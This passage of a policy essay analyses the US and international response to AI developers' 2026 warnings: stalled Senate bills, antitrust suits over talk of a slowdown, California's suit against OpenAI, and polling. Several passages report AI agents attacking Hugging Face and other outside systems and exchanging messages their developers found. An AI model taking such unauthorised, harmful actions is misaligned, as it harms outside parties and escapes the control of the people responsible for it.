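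On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal language. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI, according to Clark's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). The new name makes the wording of the Sanders–Casar bill awkward, because the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and federal agencies must now use that word even for an ordinary chatbot.

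### Bills that stalled

Senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it as early as the following week. By 16 September there was little chance of passing a law before the midterm elections, and by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). It was unclear whether the senators would even introduce a bill before the elections.

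*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several other measures that were already circulating and gained new support in the week after the insiders spoke out.

| Measure | Sponsors | What it would do | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asked for a vote, 15 September |
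| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require an off switch that a human can use | Lieu promoting it, 15 September |
| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Regulate AI comprehensively | Sponsors promoting it, 15 September |
| Ban and pause | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently; pause development until a regulator has written rules | Proposed in September |
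| Disclosure measure | A group of senators | Make certain AI companies disclose more, with the FTC enforcing it | Reported 24 September |
| AI safety bill | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Set safety rules for AI | Blocked by a Republican objection by 1 October |
| Liability bill | Hawley | Make companies liable for attacks by their agents | Planned, 30 September |

The details of the last three come from Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026), Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026), and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The White House's request in March for a law that overrides state rules had also made no progress by the end of September.

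The Hawley–Blumenthal bill predates the warnings of 2026; researchers at Apollo Research were quoting its definition of loss of control in 2025. Its sponsors changed their argument in September, when they wrote to congressional leaders that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." The two senators based their case on what the companies' agents had done in July, and the passages Solender quotes don't mention Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months. Relying on past events such as the attack on Hugging Face is sensible politics, because a senator who relies on a forecast may have to defend it in 2027.

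Opponents focused more on the developers themselves. Trump treated the executives' requests as a reason for suspicion, and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, instead told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after election day.

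Duball reports that Johnson later gave another reason, saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force and that consensus was "elusive". He accepted the developers' premise that AI is changing very quickly but drew the opposite conclusion. If a task force's report can go out of date so fast, the next one will too, and Congress could wait forever. Johnson's observation is a better argument for giving an agency the power to update the rules than for waiting. Obernolte and Lieu, who led the task force, evidently did not think the age of its report was a reason to stop, since each was sponsoring a new bill.

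Democrats generally want heavier AI regulation than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found members "all over the map" within both parties. Hawley, a Republican, used his hearing on 30 September to demand new regulation, against the wishes of the White House and much of his party. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so new regulation needs the support of several more Republicans.

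At the end of November, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to start again. The warnings drew attention to old bills for a few weeks, but not enough to get them passed with a hostile president and an election approaching.

### Slowing down as a conspiracy

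On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accuse the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent.

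The law forbids agreements, though, and companies may reach the same decision separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy to proceed. Public essays and posts that respond to each other look like similar behaviour. A later Associated Press story, carried by ABC News on 27 September, may help the subscribers more. In it, OpenAI representatives said they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Talks are not in themselves an agreement, but a judge would look at private talks between rivals more closely than at a blog post.

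The companies' natural defence is that their statements did not commit anyone to anything, which is probably true. Their critics have made the same point about the warnings all along.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help by telling companies what the government will not prosecute, but it would not have stopped this case, because private customers can sue even if regulators do not object. Only Congress could give the companies full protection.

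The White House accord doesn't protect AI developers from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that official approval without a statute gave them no immunity. Meetings about safety standards, which the accord encourages, are usually lawful. A joint limit on training, the part of Amodei's second step most likely to slow AI development, would be much riskier.

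### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot".

The phrase "warning shot" helps California, because a company that uses it can hardly argue that the danger is fanciful. But the phrase refers to what may come next, and the state has to show what OpenAI could have foreseen before July. There is better evidence for that. OpenAI's staff had come across the agents' messages in May and June. Basu also recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began attacking outside systems.

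A separate class action makes a related claim under California's computer crime law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers also cite the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Nobody knows yet how courts will treat that argument. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the law on liability for AI agents still has essential gaps, especially for the companies that develop the models.

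The attack alone was reason enough for both suits, even without the September warnings. But the suits may affect later warnings. If an executive says publicly that AI agents might attack strangers, the next plaintiff can quote the statement, so making it now carries legal risk even if no attack is imminent. This makes a public warning somewhat more credible than those of 2023, which carried little such risk. It may also make warnings rarer, if company lawyers advise silence. They would not advise silence in a share prospectus, where hiding a known risk is itself legally dangerous. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but because it had this legal reason to disclose risks, the warning is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

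### Abroad

Trump told his followers on 14 September that President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". A day later, in the headline of *Enter the hoax buster* (2026), Euronews described both Europe and China as worried about AI and Trump as dismissing the danger. Which account of China is right matters for the third step of Amodei's plan, because the Chinese government has a reason to negotiate if it worries about losing control of AI, but not if it sees only a race. Trump had an interest in portraying China as seeing only a race, since his argument against regulation depends on it.

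The United Nations Security Council met on AI on 23 September, and Altman attended. The Council had first discussed the subject in July 2023, so the warnings better explain the attention the meeting received than the meeting itself. Altman had written after Amodei's essay that companies needed the American government's help with "international coordination". The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, and one of them had just called the problem a hoax, so that coordination was difficult to get through the Council.

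A group of governments went a little further in November. Their *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl and Canada's prime minister, declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Its stated ambition was to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which implies that people will continue adopting AI and falls short of a slowdown or a halt.

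The European Union had little opportunity to respond to the September warnings because it had already made its main decisions. An amendment postponing its rules on high-risk AI took effect about six weeks before Coxon resigned, but left its rules on the most advanced models in place. By September, the EU therefore already had binding rules on loss of control, which the US federal government still lacked.

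### What polls can show

AP-NORC's October poll appeared under the headline *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Supporters of pacing can fairly quote it against Trump, since it suggests that their aim is popular. But it doesn't show that the warnings made that aim popular, because a single poll measures opinion at one moment, and many Americans may already have thought the same in August. People who answered "too fast" may also have been worried about jobs, electricity bills or fake videos, and may never have heard of Amodei.

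Anthropic's own polling comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Between August and September, the share of American adults who expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose by five points. If the samples had been random, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about two points, so expectations probably did rise. But the question was about ability, and people who now think AI is more capable may be more hopeful, more frightened or both. New models also came out that month, and hacking had been in the news for months, so two polls aren't enough to separate the effect of the warnings from these other influences.

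An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning because the researcher decides who reads it. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised belief in an AI catastrophe, so warnings like September's can change minds, at least for the length of a survey. It is unclear whether the effect lasts after the president has called the danger a hoax. His supporters may have become less worried while his opponents became more worried, and a national average would hide both changes.

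The midterm elections of 3 November are even harder to interpret, because voters chose between candidates who differed on dozens of subjects, and the AI industry's super PACs paid for advertising on both sides of the regulation argument. The election could still affect policy by changing who controls the agenda. Before the vote, Lieu had privately proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House. Such a committee could summon the developers and ask them, under oath, for the dates and probabilities their essays left out.
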